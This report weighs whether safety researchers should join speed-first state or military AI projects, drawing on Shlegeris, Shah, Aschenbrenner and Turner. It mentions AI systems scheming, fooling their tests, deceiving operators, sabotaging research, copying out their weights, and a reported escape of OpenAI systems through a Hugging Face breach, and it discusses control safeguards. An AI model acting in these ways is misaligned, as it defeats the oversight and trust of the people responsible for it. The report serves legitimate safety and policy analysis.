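# Can AI safety researchers do useful work inside a government or military project built for speed?

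## What a speed-first AI project is, and how close governments are to one

A speed-first AI project is a government or military-linked AI programme whose leaders judge it mainly by how soon it delivers capability. The usual reason for the hurry is competition with a rival state, which in American debate is nearly always China. The leaders still need people who understand how advanced AI systems go wrong, so they may offer a job to a researcher whose chief worry is a catastrophic accident or the loss of human control over the system. The researcher would have access to secrets and would work for people who want the capability before the rival has it.

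The researcher can take the post, refuse it, or take it only on conditions. People disagree about which is best partly for moral reasons, but much of the disagreement is about whether safety researchers change what the project does or whether their presence mainly makes racing look responsible. No fully state-run project to build general AI is publicly known, so much of the evidence comes from related cases, especially secret weapons programmes, AI companies and defence AI work.

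### The terms, and three meanings of "useful"

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims its developers did not intend. A mild example is a coding model that learns to fool its tests instead of writing working code. A misaligned AGI could work against attempts to correct it.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers in nuclear power and aviation have long written them. For an AI model, the argument might be that the model lacks the skill to do a certain kind of damage, or that its operators would catch an attempt in time. Stop authority is the formal power to block a training run, a test or a deployment until the project meets a safety condition. A safety case has little effect unless someone with stop authority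 must accept it before work continues.

A security clearance is official permission to see classified information. If the government withdraws a researcher's clearance, the researcher usually loses the job too, even if the employer wants to keep them. Compartmentation means limiting each person to the classified information their own task requires. A cleared researcher who tests a model for dangerous behaviour may therefore never learn what the model is for or what another team has found.

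In this report, an insider is a safety researcher whom a speed-first project employs, borrows from another organisation or clears to work within it. Insiders can have effects, good or bad, well beyond the system they work on. They may produce exportable research, meaning safety work done in one organisation that another can easily adopt. They may also provide legitimation, meaning the use of safety staff or safety work to make a risky programme acceptable without making it safer.

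People who argue about whether insiders are useful often have different achievements in mind. The most modest is finding and fixing a technical hazard, such as a model that behaves well only when it detects a test. Blocking a dangerous step is harder, because it requires the authority to halt work or influence over someone who has that authority. The hardest is changing the project's pace or aim by persuading its leaders to slow down, to use a lead over the rival for safety work, or to seek an agreement with the rival.

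Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, sketched a situation that shows the difference between these in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series. Staff at a government AGI project get ambiguous measurements of a new system's alignment and consider delaying the next training run by three months. Then they receive intelligence reports that China has stolen the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and is racing ahead. An insider who can make the measurements clearer gives the leaders a better-informed choice. An insider with the authority to stop work can impose the three-month delay, at least until a superior takes that authority away. But earlier decisions about security, pace and relations with China created the dilemma, and only someone with influence over those decisions could have prevented it. A project can also fix many hazards without ever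 slowing down.

### From supplier to state laboratory

"Government AI project" can mean anything from a software purchase to a fenced site in the desert. Four arrangements show the range. For a researcher considering joining one, the most important differences are who pays the salary and who makes the final decisions.

| Arrangement | Who employs the researcher | Who can overrule the researcher |
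|---|---|---|
| A company sells its models to a military | The company | Company managers, on how to build and test the model; the military, on how to use it within the contract |
| Cleared company staff work in an agency | Still the company | The agency's officials, who control access to the work, as well as the company's managers |
| Government-directed development | A contractor, or a joint venture of several companies | The employer's managers, and above them the agency that pays and sets the milestones |
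| One centralised state project | The state, or a contractor that runs the site for it | The project's director, and above the director the head of government |

Any of the four arrangements can be speed-first, since the term describes how leaders judge the work, not who owns the computers. The arrangements also overlap. Aschenbrenner thought literal nationalisation was possible but expected a smoother arrangement, such as a relationship like the one the US Department of Defense has with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or a joint venture between cloud providers, AI companies and the government that the companies join more or less voluntarily. Formally, that would be government-directed development, but he described it as functionally a project of the national security state.

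Researchers have less bargaining power as state control grows. An employee of a company that sells to the military can resign, join a competitor and say a good deal about why. A researcher in the centralised project has no competitor to join, and most of what they know is classified. Aschenbrenner, who supported such a project, expected the core team of a few hundred people to face extreme vetting, constant monitoring, work in a SCIF (a secure facility for handling secret intelligence) and "reduced freedom to leave".

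A single national project, however, has no domestic competitor. Competing companies can each fear that a pause will only hand the lead to another company, so, as Aschenbrenner noted, they would have to coordinate before any of them could use a lead to work on safety. In a national project, an insider can change the whole country's effort by winning the argument for a pause. But the project still faces the foreign rival that made it speed-first.

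### Where the idea came from

The best-known official proposal came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which Congress created in 2000 to report on the security side of the two countries' economic relations. The first recommendation in the USCC's *2024 Report to Congress*, which its twelve members approved unanimously in November 2024, was that Congress set up and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race for and obtain AGI. The name refers to the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs. The report defines AGI as systems that are at least as good as people across all cognitive domains and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task.

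They specified two actions. Congress should give the executive branch broad multiyear contracting authority, with funding, for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The secretary of defense should give items in the AI supply chain a "DX rating", the top priority grade in the federal system for defence orders, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders ahead of others. The plan is therefore closer to government-directed development by private firms than to the centralised state project its label suggests. Neither action concerns safety, so an insider in a programme built to this outline would have to introduce the safety conditions.

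The proposal drew criticism on the day the commission's report appeared. *An influential congressional commission is calling for a militarized race*, an essay by a freelance journalist, objected that the call for a race rested on "threadbare evidence". A fuller reply came the following spring in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025). Matt Chessen is a former diplomat at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and Craig Martell was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer. They accepted that the United States should lead in AGI but criticised the Manhattan Project as a model. They argued that a secret, centralised military effort would concentrate power and destroy public trust, and that it could start a contest in building power plants and data centres, which China is good at. They also doubted that AGI would be a "wonder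 weapon", and expected a general-purpose technology whose value depends on how widely a society uses it.

Their alternative was modelled on the Apollo programme, the public, civilian project that put people on the Moon. By their figures, the Manhattan and Apollo programmes each took roughly 0.4 per cent of American GDP a year, or about $100 billion a year today. The Apollo-style plan includes heavy spending on safety and security research, as well as careful diplomacy with China. Even with the same budget and employer, a safety researcher could publish a warning in the open programme but would need permission in the secret one.

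Earlier in 2024, Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* had forecast that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected the government to respond as it had to Covid, late and then all at once. AI revenues would soar, and models would show their first frightening capabilities, perhaps by helping novices make bioweapons or by hacking critical systems unaided. Officials might also discover Chinese infiltration of the leading AI companies. Around 2026 or 2027, officials would start asking whether the country needed a Manhattan Project for AGI. Aschenbrenner insisted that his main claim was descriptive, though he also argued at length that such a project is the only sane option. He admitted that he had no great confidence in the government's competence to run it, but he had even less in the companies'.

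### Where things stood in December 2026

Part of that forecast had come true by the end of 2026. According to *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026), an AFP report in the Khaleej Times, OpenAI's autonomous systems had escaped their constraints several times, beginning with a July breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and attitudes to AI in Washington had soured. The government's response was much smaller than a crash programme.

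On 4 October President Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", a task force that works on AI policy and builds no models. Its name follows an executive order of 29 September that told federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New 'Super Intelligence Force' On AI*. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, chief technology officer of the Pentagon, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office, as the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). They answer to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. The Pentagon had already adopted an AI strategy built around speed in January.

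The Force has 120 days to report, which gives it until the start of February 2027 if counted from the announcement. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the subjects in its charter include AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation. The Force is also to examine whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass their systems' safeguards. Two House Democrats doubted that it would achieve much, and one, Josh Gottheimer, asked whether it was a public-relations exercise.

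Clayton's view of the race matters more here than the organisation chart. "The risk of not being first is high," he told the *Wall Street Journal*, in a statement that the Khaleej Times carried. He reasoned that coming second would increase the dangers, particularly from adversaries, and that coming first would put the United States in a better position to deal with them. This is the premise of a speed-first project. An official who holds it will see a request for a three-month delay as a request to take on more risk, and an insider who wants the delay has to answer that argument directly.

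The nearest thing to a large state-led AI programme is the Genesis Mission, which the Department of Energy runs. People compared it to the Manhattan Project when the White House launched it in November 2025, but its purpose is to accelerate science. The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025) describes an initiative to build "the world's most powerful scientific platform". According to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*, the mission's director, Darío Gil, told an event audience that the goal is to double, within a decade, the productivity and impact of the trillion dollars the country spends on research each year. National laboratories, universities and companies apply in teams and usually keep ownership of what they invent. The awards are public, and the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) brought the first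 year's total to 297 projects.

Genesis also has far less money than a true Manhattan or Apollo effort would need. In November 2026, FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reported commitments of more than $5 billion from about 15 agencies and $2.5 billion from industry, much of it in computing time and access to models. Both chambers of Congress had rejected a White House request for a $1.2 billion AI and quantum office at the department, and a Senate draft offered about $468 million for Genesis-related work. The Senate figure is less than half of one per cent of what Chessen and Martell estimate a year of a Manhattan or Apollo effort would cost. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) describes Gil disputing reports that his office had diverted other research funds to Genesis. A safety researcher could do worthwhile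 work in a programme like this, but the programme is not a race to AGI.

A search of American news coverage from October to early December 2026 found no official plan for a state-run AGI project, but it did find calls for a government takeover. Ackerman's column *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) argued for one at the end of October, opposing the position that the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) took in June. In Congress, the pressure was for restraint. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes Representative Yassamin Ansari, who wanted to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and the proposals collected in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) concern incident reporting, audits,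 and a government power to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. That power would let an outside regulator stop a deployment without relying on an insider.

The realistic posts for a researcher weighing an offer at the end of 2026 are therefore toward the top of the table. Intelligence agencies may create more of them, since they have sought a larger role in evaluating advanced models, according to a *Washington Post* report relayed by Outlook India. Aschenbrenner's window runs until the end of 2028, and a government whose officials already think like Clayton could move down the table quickly after a bad enough scare.

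Nearly all of this evidence is American, because American commissions publish their recommendations and American budgets are debated in public. A Chinese project or a secret American one could be further along and leave far less public evidence. Aschenbrenner points out in a footnote that Congress and the Vice President did not know about the Manhattan Project.

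## The case for working inside

In *Ten people on the inside*, a short post from January 2025, Buck Shlegeris (2025) imagines a developer that is in a rush and only pays lip service to safety, and asks what a handful of worried employees could still do there. Shlegeris works at Redwood Research, an organisation that works on keeping AI systems under control even when they are misaligned. He is writing about an AI company, but a researcher who joined a state project built for speed could easily end up in the same position.

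### Ten worried employees

Shlegeris describes four levels of caution. The most careful developer works to a safety case, which he takes to mean less than a 1 per cent chance that its AIs escape in the first year of deployment, and less than 5 per cent if a model is trying pretty hard to get round the safety measures. He doubts that competition will let developers hold to this standard. A "rushed reasonable developer" would like to be careful but has too little time. A "rushed unreasonable developer" is bad at safety measures and unwilling to put much effort into them. In an "existential war", the developer is fighting an enemy and considers losing to its own AI no worse than losing to that enemy.

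The ten employees work for a rushed, unreasonable developer. Their company sometimes talks about the risks of AGI, but it does not take misalignment very seriously, and it may take scheming (a model hiding its aims while it pursues them) least seriously. Shlegeris thinks there may be no more political will than this if AGI arrives soon. He worries that safety researchers plan too much for a responsible developer with a comfortable lead.

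The ten have the same three jobs as they would at a responsible company. They can gather concrete evidence of risk, so that more of their colleagues want to address it. They can add safety measures that make the AI less likely to escape or cause some other serious problem. They can also do alignment research, aiming for a model that people can hand decisions to with as little worry as possible.

The safety researchers have very little political capital, so their position is safe only while the company finds it easier to let them carry on than to fire them. Any measure they propose must use little computing power, because they will not get much, and must not slow down other people's work, or it will soon be undone. They can build something as complicated as they like for their own use, but whatever they ask of other teams has to be very simple. Shlegeris favours research on AI control, meaning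 safeguards that should hold even if the model is working against them, partly because one team can do most of the work that many of these safeguards need.

He concludes that ten people are much better than none and could substantially reduce the risk if they are really thoughtful about it. He is arguing about what should be possible, and he gives no figure for the reduction and no example of a team that achieved one.

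Much of its promise comes from people outside the company, where Shlegeris expects to find many more who worry about these risks. The ten can use any exportable research these outsiders produce without having to invent it themselves. If one irresponsible company has a clear lead, he suggests that more responsible companies behind it should perhaps prioritize research the leader can adopt over making their own systems safer. If several companies are level, the staff of the irresponsible one should concentrate on preventing a catastrophe there and leave research that benefits everyone to people elsewhere.

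### What the commenters disputed

Some of the people who commented on the post do this kind of work, and several commenters thought Shlegeris was too hopeful. One argument was about how much computing power the team would get. Shlegeris sometimes imagined it having 3 per cent of the company's total. A commenter who had persuaded him to go that high reasoned that ten people among roughly 1,000 researchers are 1 per cent of the headcount, but that some of their requests, such as monitoring how the company uses its own models, would be so obviously reasonable that they could get somewhat more than a proportional share of computing power.

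Rohin Shah, who leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, also started at 1 per cent but lowered his estimate to 0.3 per cent, or perhaps 1 per cent for an unusually well-chosen ten. He pointed out that safety staff are not among the heavy users of computing power, and that the company presumably sees their work as less useful than its other researchers' work. Another commenter thought 3 per cent was probably more than OpenAI's safety team had actually received from the company's pledge of "20 per cent". Shah did not think much depended on the tenfold gap between estimates, because he believes a team can do useful safety work with 0.3 per cent.

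Shah's main objection was that "approximately zero useful things" leave everyone else's work untouched. He thought Shlegeris underestimated how complicated production systems are and how constrained the companies that build them are. Even getting information, he said, means bothering busy people. A second commenter agreed, adding that engineers who have just got something working move on to the next task and will not risk breaking it without a good reason. The reply was that Shah was generalising from Google, whose production systems are more complicated than most, and that the ten would mostly work on models used inside the company. Shah allowed that checking afterwards what internally used models had done was a likely exception. He said this would make some people's work a little harder, but the team could combine it with analysis that the developer wanted anyway.

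Shah explained the difficulty more fully in a December 2025 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin. A model such as Google's Gemini has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements at once, including speed, obedience to instructions and competence in many languages. A change that improves safety can unexpectedly interfere with several others. Shah's team knows of far more improvements than it can make, and its bottleneck is getting the obvious ones into the product. Filters outside the model are easier to change than the model itself.

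This narrows the disagreement considerably. Safeguards around a model can meet or nearly meet Shlegeris's two limits, but changes to the model itself usually cannot. The ten people could therefore make it harder for a misaligned system to do damage, but they would have much more trouble changing how the company trains it.

The commenters also disagreed about whether ten ordinary safety researchers could manage the office politics. Shah thought that ten picked at random would probably not accomplish much. The person who replied conceded most of this, saying that at least some of them would need hustle and political skill that is "atypical (but not totally absent)" in the field. In a 2026 comment, Shah wrote that his own team tends to prefer "wizard power" to "king power", roughly the ability to make things work over the ability to command people. His example of where the difference matters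 was the time staff spend networking to get safety measures adopted. A team with that preference may be excellent at building safeguards but still need someone else to get them accepted.

One commenter listed three reasons why even measures that place little burden on the company might fail. The company might restrict information sharing between teams, so the safety team could not inspect risky work directly and would have to persuade every other team to inspect its own. Managers might decide that people who worry about misalignment are a constant nuisance and stop hiring them. Or, as AI took over more of the research, the leaders might move the important work into a small, trusted group unknown to the rest of the company.

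Shah wrote in answer to the point about silos that information flows poorly in any fast-moving organisation with more than a thousand people, and that companies have to work against this. Some companies also restrict information on purpose. Gizmodo's *A Top Engineer Reveals OpenAI's Culture of Secrets and Chaos* describes how OpenAI divides it among separate internal chat spaces with different levels of permission. The secret inner group is the more serious objection, because ten people who do not know about the dangerous system cannot monitor it, even with a larger budget or better manners.

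Another reader asked whether the post implies that fewer safety staff should resign in protest. A commenter who had talked to many people who left AI companies said that most left because the work was unpleasant and they expected to do better research elsewhere. The commenter usually advises against leaving a company with very few safety staff, though it depends on the person's skills. At Anthropic, where many employees would try to put reasonable measures in place, one more adds much less. If that is right, the first few insiders in any project matter most, and a state project that has just begun hiring might not have any yet.

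### From a company to a state project

A speed-first state project would probably begin as one of Shlegeris's two classes of rushed developer. It could move into the existential-war class if its leaders feared the rival enough, and Jay Clayton's remark about the risk of not being first suggests that this could happen. Suppose the leaders regard losing control of the AI and losing to the rival as equally bad. They should then accept a three-month delay only if it reduces the chance of losing control by more than it raises the chance of losing to the rival. If the delay lowers the first risk by two percentage points and raises the second by five, they will refuse, and an insider who accepts their premises and numbers cannot call them irrational. A measure that causes no delay avoids this trade-off, so even leaders who think they are in a fight to the death have reason to accept it. The advice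 to choose measures that need few resources and cause little disruption therefore applies well to these projects too.

The conditions that let the ten put such measures in place carry over less well.

**Freedom to start things.** Shlegeris's company is a "do-ocracy", as he says many startups are, in which staff can try most things without asking. Staff in a military or intelligence organisation work on approved tasks, and a state project would add milestones set from above. An engineer can show initiative by adding a monitoring tool to a company's internal systems, but security officers might well treat the same addition to a classified network as a breach. The assumption that staff have this freedom largely fails in a centralised state project and holds up best where a company merely sells models to the military.

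But the chain of command can also help. In the startup, any team that finds a safeguard annoying can press to have it removed, whereas the director of a state project who is convinced that the safeguard matters can order every team to use it. Shlegeris's second limit then becomes much looser, since people can be told to put up with some inconvenience. The insiders have fewer people to persuade, but if they can't persuade the director, they may have no other way to get the safeguard adopted. Results would probably vary more among state projects than among companies.

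Some designs for a state project would give officials a reason to consult safety researchers inside it. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how the United States might run such a project, calls for safeguards comparable to the nuclear chain of command, so that no person or small group could use superintelligence unchecked. It also calls for speed, on the grounds that the race is already under way. Officials who had to approve the use of a system would still need someone to explain how it might fail, and a safety researcher with a security clearance would be an obvious person to ask. However, these safeguards are meant to stop people from misusing power, and a misaligned system could cause harm even when an official gives it a proper order.

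**Tolerance of a harmless team.** The company keeps the ten because firing them would be more trouble than leaving them alone. It can expect awkward questions from the press and its own staff if it dismisses its safety team. A secret project would face fewer of those questions, and the government can remove a researcher by withdrawing a clearance. But extreme vetting should make specialists slow to replace, which gives managers a reason to keep the ones they have. Managers would probably still tolerate the team while it asks for little. They might stop hiring troublesome people, though, which is a more serious concern in a centralised project because no domestic competitor could hire those people instead.

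Classification does the most damage to help from outside, because research can enter a secret project more easily than questions can leave it. An insider can read a public paper on monitoring models and apply it the next day, but cannot tell the researchers who wrote it that the method failed on the secret system, or how it failed. Outside researchers would have to guess what the project needed and design methods that work on systems they have never seen.

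Some outside research may still transfer well. When Wiblin asked which outside work had been most useful to Google DeepMind, Shah named Redwood's research on AI control. He said the company had always planned to monitor its models, but Redwood had supplied a better way to judge how well the monitoring worked, which distinguished between models that developers can trust and more capable ones that they cannot. Shah expects that, in the medium term, his company will rely on arguments of this kind to show that Gemini is safe from misalignment when used internally. A classified project could adopt such a general method with little loss. This is another reason to publish methods that require few resources early, since the people who will need them may later be unable to ask for them.

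Computing power is probably a smaller obstacle than it looked in the comment thread. In a core team of 300, a size within the range Aschenbrenner expected, ten people would be 3.3 per cent of the staff. If their share of computing power were as far below their share of staff as in Shah's estimate, they would have about 1 per cent. If half of Chessen and Martell's $100 billion a year went on computing, that 1 per cent would be worth $500 million a year. This estimate rests on guesses, but it suggests that a lack of permission would limit the ten long before a lack of computing power did.

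All of this assumes the ten belong to the core team. A secret inner group might develop in a company, but a centralised state project would be one from the start, and compartmentation could create smaller groups within it. A clearance alone would not be enough, so before joining, a researcher would have to ask which systems that clearance would let them examine.

A state project might be a better place to work on security than a careless company, because its leaders would already be afraid of a foreign service stealing the model's weights. Controls that stop a spy from copying the weights out of the building also make it harder for a misaligned model to send out a copy of itself. An insider could therefore argue for tighter controls on grounds the leaders already accept, without having to convince anybody that the model might be scheming. The overlap is only partial, because a model can also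 do harm from inside the building, for example by sabotaging the research it is helping with. But a commander does not want a system that sabotages its users either. One commenter on *Ten people on the inside* suggested looking for safety measures that make the main product more useful, and in a military project improving reliability would be the most promising.

### Other reasons to take the post

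Another reason to work inside is that the project may go ahead whatever one researcher decides. A government that believes it must beat China will not cancel its plans because a safety specialist turned down a job. Refusing leaves the system just as dangerous, unless the refusal changes someone else's mind or the job goes to someone better or worse.

A second reason is that insiders learn about AI developments earlier. In *How useful is the information you get* (2026), Shlegeris guessed that, for a well-connected outsider like himself, access to one company's private information would be worth about as much as seeing everything semi-public about AI two and a half months early. Company staff he asked gave similar answers, though he had not done a proper survey. Insiders have sometimes had a much longer lead. OpenAI finished the main phase of training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing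 it, and kept the advances behind its o1 reasoning model secret for about ten months.

Shlegeris thinks the most valuable private knowledge is about safety work itself, such as how companies train their models to behave and which problems keep coming up. It would also help to know how the people in charge react to evidence of misalignment, which an outsider can hardly judge.

Two and a half months is not long, and Shlegeris thinks he can make reasonable decisions from outside for now. He expects insiders' advantage to shrink while competition pushes companies to release models quickly. It could grow sharply if one developer got far enough ahead to keep its best systems to itself. Each month would then matter more because research would be moving faster. A classified project could keep its best systems to itself even without a lead, since it has no customers waiting for a release. Outsiders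 would also lose the gossip that Shlegeris relies on.

Two other essays describe what outsiders could miss. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* argues that if AI systems sped up AI research so much that they overtook people in every interesting field, a company could keep this secret even without government involvement, and outsiders would be cut off from the most important decisions. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* estimates that frontier capabilities currently exist for about three to nine months before the public hears of them, and expects that at first only the leaders, the security staff and a few teams would know about AGI. This is a strong reason to want a careful person on one of those teams, but it doesn't support joining any other team in the same organization.

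An early warning is useful only if the insider can act on it. One commenter on *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* advised potential whistleblowers to decide in advance what they would need to see before acting, whom they would contact and what evidence would convince that person. In a state project, the most useful contact may be an official who is already cleared to hear the warning.

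Officials may therefore believe a colleague when they would dismiss an outside critic. The colleague has at least two advantages. One is evidence from the project's own system. A commenter on *Ten people on the inside* noted that an irresponsible developer might block embarrassing research by its own staff, but might also be sceptical of research done elsewhere. The other is knowledge of the project's constraints. Shah advised people who want a company to adopt a safety measure to treat it as apathetic rather than hostile, and to explain exactly what it should do and why nothing else it cares about will suffer. Someone who has never seen the project would struggle to explain this.

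However, being a colleague does not give a researcher much leverage. Greenblatt, in *Ryan Greenblatt's shortform*, doubted that pressure from ordinary employees could sway Anthropic's leaders on high-stakes decisions, but thought that empirical evidence might change their views. Greenblatt helped develop the ideas in Shlegeris's post, so this doubt comes from someone sympathetic to its argument. His view also fits the state project well. In Aschenbrenner's example of the ambiguous alignment measurements, a letter with ten signatures would probably not win the three-month delay, but a test in which the model plainly deceived its operators might.

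People who work on safety inside companies defend their jobs in fairly modest terms. Shah told Wiblin that company safety teams are "probably the biggest force" in the technical steps developers actually take to make their systems safe. In 2026 he also complained that people constantly push him towards strategies that destroy his ability to do anything and bring almost no gain in safety. If he is right, outside critics can weaken the insiders they want to succeed. He has an obvious interest in believing his job is worthwhile, but he also told Wiblin at length how little his team can change at any one time.

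The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave a more tentative defence when he joined Anthropic. He thought working there might be his best way to help the transition to advanced AI go well, partly because he could help design the character and written principles of Claude, the company's model. A state project would need similar principles, including rules about whose orders the system obeys and when it should refuse. Whoever drafted them could affect the system's behaviour without delaying a training run.

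Carlsmith was not confident that Anthropic was the best place for him, but he considered it plausible enough to be worth finding out more directly. That is a sensible way to choose an employer, provided one can leave if the job turns out to be the wrong one. Leaving would be much harder in a state project like the one Aschenbrenner describes.

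## The case for refusing to take part

People who would refuse the job are not much reassured by the option to quit later. They argue that a safety researcher who does the job well can make a dangerous project faster or make it look responsible, and may stop noticing this after years inside. They also think that by refusing publicly, a researcher can tell outsiders something that an employee cannot. Researchers developed much of this case in online disputes about taking safety jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and parts of it apply differently when the employer is a state.

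### Safety work can speed the project up

Insiders find it easiest to get a safety measure adopted when it also makes the product more useful. Critics see this as the problem with the work. Their usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's choices between its outputs. Safety-minded researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published it in 2017, hoping to teach AI systems goals that are too complicated to write down. OpenAI later used it to turn text generators into assistants that follow instructions, including ChatGPT, which rival companies rushed to match. The critics conclude that the researchers contributed more to starting this race than to making it safe.

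The same could happen in a military project. A commander will hesitate to rely on a model that misreads orders, so its faults limit its use. Suppose the model fails badly on 2 per cent of missions, so the commander uses it on only 100 missions a year and sees two bad failures. If a safety researcher halves the failure rate and the commander then uses the model on 300 missions a year, the number of bad failures rises to three.

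The same objection applies to AI control. Good monitoring might persuade a director to let a possibly misaligned model help build its successor, when the director would otherwise have kept it switched off.

But the researcher's fix reduces failures if the commander was never going to wait. Using the faulty model on all 300 missions would cause six failures, and the fix would prevent three of them. Leaders who judge a project by speed are the least likely to wait. IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals* quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, as saying that "speed defines victory in the AI era". It also reports that Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once ran the Pentagon's Project Maven, questioned whether fast deployment was compromising rigorous testing.

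The project can also find other people to make its models usable. Most engineers who teach models to follow instructions do not think much about losing control of AI and would not quit over it. A worried researcher can leave that work to them and test for deception instead, which is more likely to delay a deployment than to hasten it. This reply is weaker in a state project, where slow vetting makes each cleared specialist harder to replace. The contribution argument is therefore a good reason for a rare expert to decline a job fixing whatever is holding deployment back, but a poor reason to decline a job finding faults.

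### How a safety team can make a project look responsible

A safety team may help a project's leaders avoid outside oversight even if it never speeds up the work. The leaders can hire researchers whom outsiders respect, then point to them when a legislator asks about catastrophic risk. The legislator cannot judge the system but recognises the names, and stops pressing for an independent inspection or a legal limit. The leaders then make the same decisions, on the same dates, as they would have without the team. The researchers don't have to lie or even know that this is happening.

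Critics say researchers often help the race without meaning to. A researcher who gives cheerful interviews about alignment techniques but never mentions wanting the whole industry to stop leaves listeners thinking that the experts have things under control. Companies encourage this by letting staff speak to the media if they are careful about what they say. In one online argument, a critic said that researchers who lose that permission for calling the race reckless should consider leaving the company. A Google DeepMind safety researcher answered that press officers are only doing their ordinary job, and that their caution is little evidence of whether engineers will accept a safeguard.

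If a project is using safety staff to legitimize itself, its leaders will mention them in public assurances but keep them out of the decisions those assurances cover. After a few years, nobody will be able to name a test, launch or contract that the staff stopped. The assurances alone are weak evidence, because a company with a powerful safety team would presumably give them too. OpenAI, for example, cited the involvement of its safety researchers as a safeguard in its Pentagon contract.

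Google's negotiations with the Pentagon in early 2026 are a partial test. The Pentagon wanted AI companies to allow "all lawful use" of their models, without specific bans on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, wrote a 25-page counter-proposal with contract limits and a review body that managers could not quietly dissolve. *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* (Turner, 2026) says that Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, passed the proposal to senior policy staff, who never answered Turner. Google signed in late April. Turner questions whether colleagues who stay in order to steer the company are steering it at all.

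Senior managers had meanwhile been telling Turner that Google would not sign. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer there, told Bloomberg that the company responded to worried staff by encouraging them to trust its leaders, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. Staff seem to have been given reassurance but no influence. But Turner (2026) also reports in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that Google stopped bidding for a drone contract, apparently because of an ethics review, which suggests that people inside the company could still stop some military work. He doubts that such a review can do much under the new contract, because the military will not tell Google what it uses the model for. Google disputes that it ignored him. A spokesperson told Business Insider that the company had been receptive to his ideas, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer de la Google a demisionat din cauza acordului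 companiei*.

The Google case fits the last step of the legitimation argument, in which the decision stays the same. It does not show that safety staff calmed outsiders, and about 600 employees were publicly protesting by the time Google signed.

Defenders of inside work argue that a mass refusal might remove everyone who takes catastrophe seriously and still leave legislators reassured that the project is safe. Much ordinary product work, such as stopping a model from flattering users or cheating on its tests, can pass for alignment research in front of a legislator. Most of the people who do it would stay, and leaders could present them as the safety team. This argument is good for researchers unknown outside the project but weaker for famous ones, because their names are what reassured legislators.

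A secret state project cannot show its safety team to the public, but it still has to satisfy a few cleared legislators and officials. Because they cannot ask an independent expert for a second opinion, a respected researcher's presence may persuade them more easily than it would a newspaper reader. It therefore matters a great deal whether the researcher can brief them without the project's director in the room.

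### What staying does to a person's judgement

The argument from drift is that insiders gradually come to think like the people around them. They like their colleagues, the mission seems urgent, and their careers depend on getting along. Each new compromise looks small beside the ones they have already made.

Turner uses Hassabis's story as an example. Hassabis says the terms of Google's 2014 purchase of DeepMind barred military and intelligence use of its technology. He later tried to give DeepMind a semi-independent legal structure, but Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, refused. Hassabis told his biographer that he then focused on building trust so that he would have a say when a safety issue came up. In February 2025 he co-wrote the announcement that dropped Google's bans on AI for weapons and surveillance, and he later said the company's principles had not changed. Turner thinks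 a person in that position has worse incentives than a formal board, because they own shares in the company, are friends with their colleagues and tie their self-image to the place.

Turner is a disappointed opponent, and he cannot know what changed Hassabis's mind. Hassabis has said that Google needs to work with governments so that democratic values win out, and someone could come to believe that without any pressure. The worry is still hard to dismiss, because outsiders can rarely tell whether a person's views shifted under pressure or through honest learning, and insiders may not be able to either.

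Fear can have a similar effect. One former OpenAI researcher recalled being scared of annoying people enough to get fired, even when he hardly cared whether he stayed or left.

A state project would make all this worse. Researchers with security clearance cannot check their judgement with friends outside the project, because they are not allowed to describe what they are judging. Their picture of the rival comes from intelligence reports that they can discuss only with colleagues who have read the same reports. If the country is at war, or thinks it soon will be, doubt can start to feel like disloyalty.

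However, refusing does not solve the problem for the project. When people with scruples resign, the staff as a whole becomes more accommodating, even if nobody who remains has changed their mind. If they never join, the staff is more accommodating from the start. Some insiders also keep their judgement for years. Turner, for example, had worked at Google DeepMind for more than two years when he decided he could not stay. Drift is a reason to distrust one's own future opinions, so someone who joins anyway would do well to write down beforehand what would make them leave.

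### What a refusal tells outsiders

When an employee calls the project reckless but keeps working there, listeners may reasonably conclude that the danger can't be so great. Someone who gives up the salary and the access is harder to dismiss, especially if the project badly needs them.

Turner applied this reasoning about scarcity when he planned his campaign at Google. He guessed that the company would hardly notice if 100 ordinary research engineers left, but that ten people it could not easily replace might sway it. He eventually placed his hopes in one person, Jeff Dean, the chief scientist, who had signed a public pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. He thought any larger group would be vulnerable, because managers could offer a few members enormous bonuses to stay and the others would lose their nerve.

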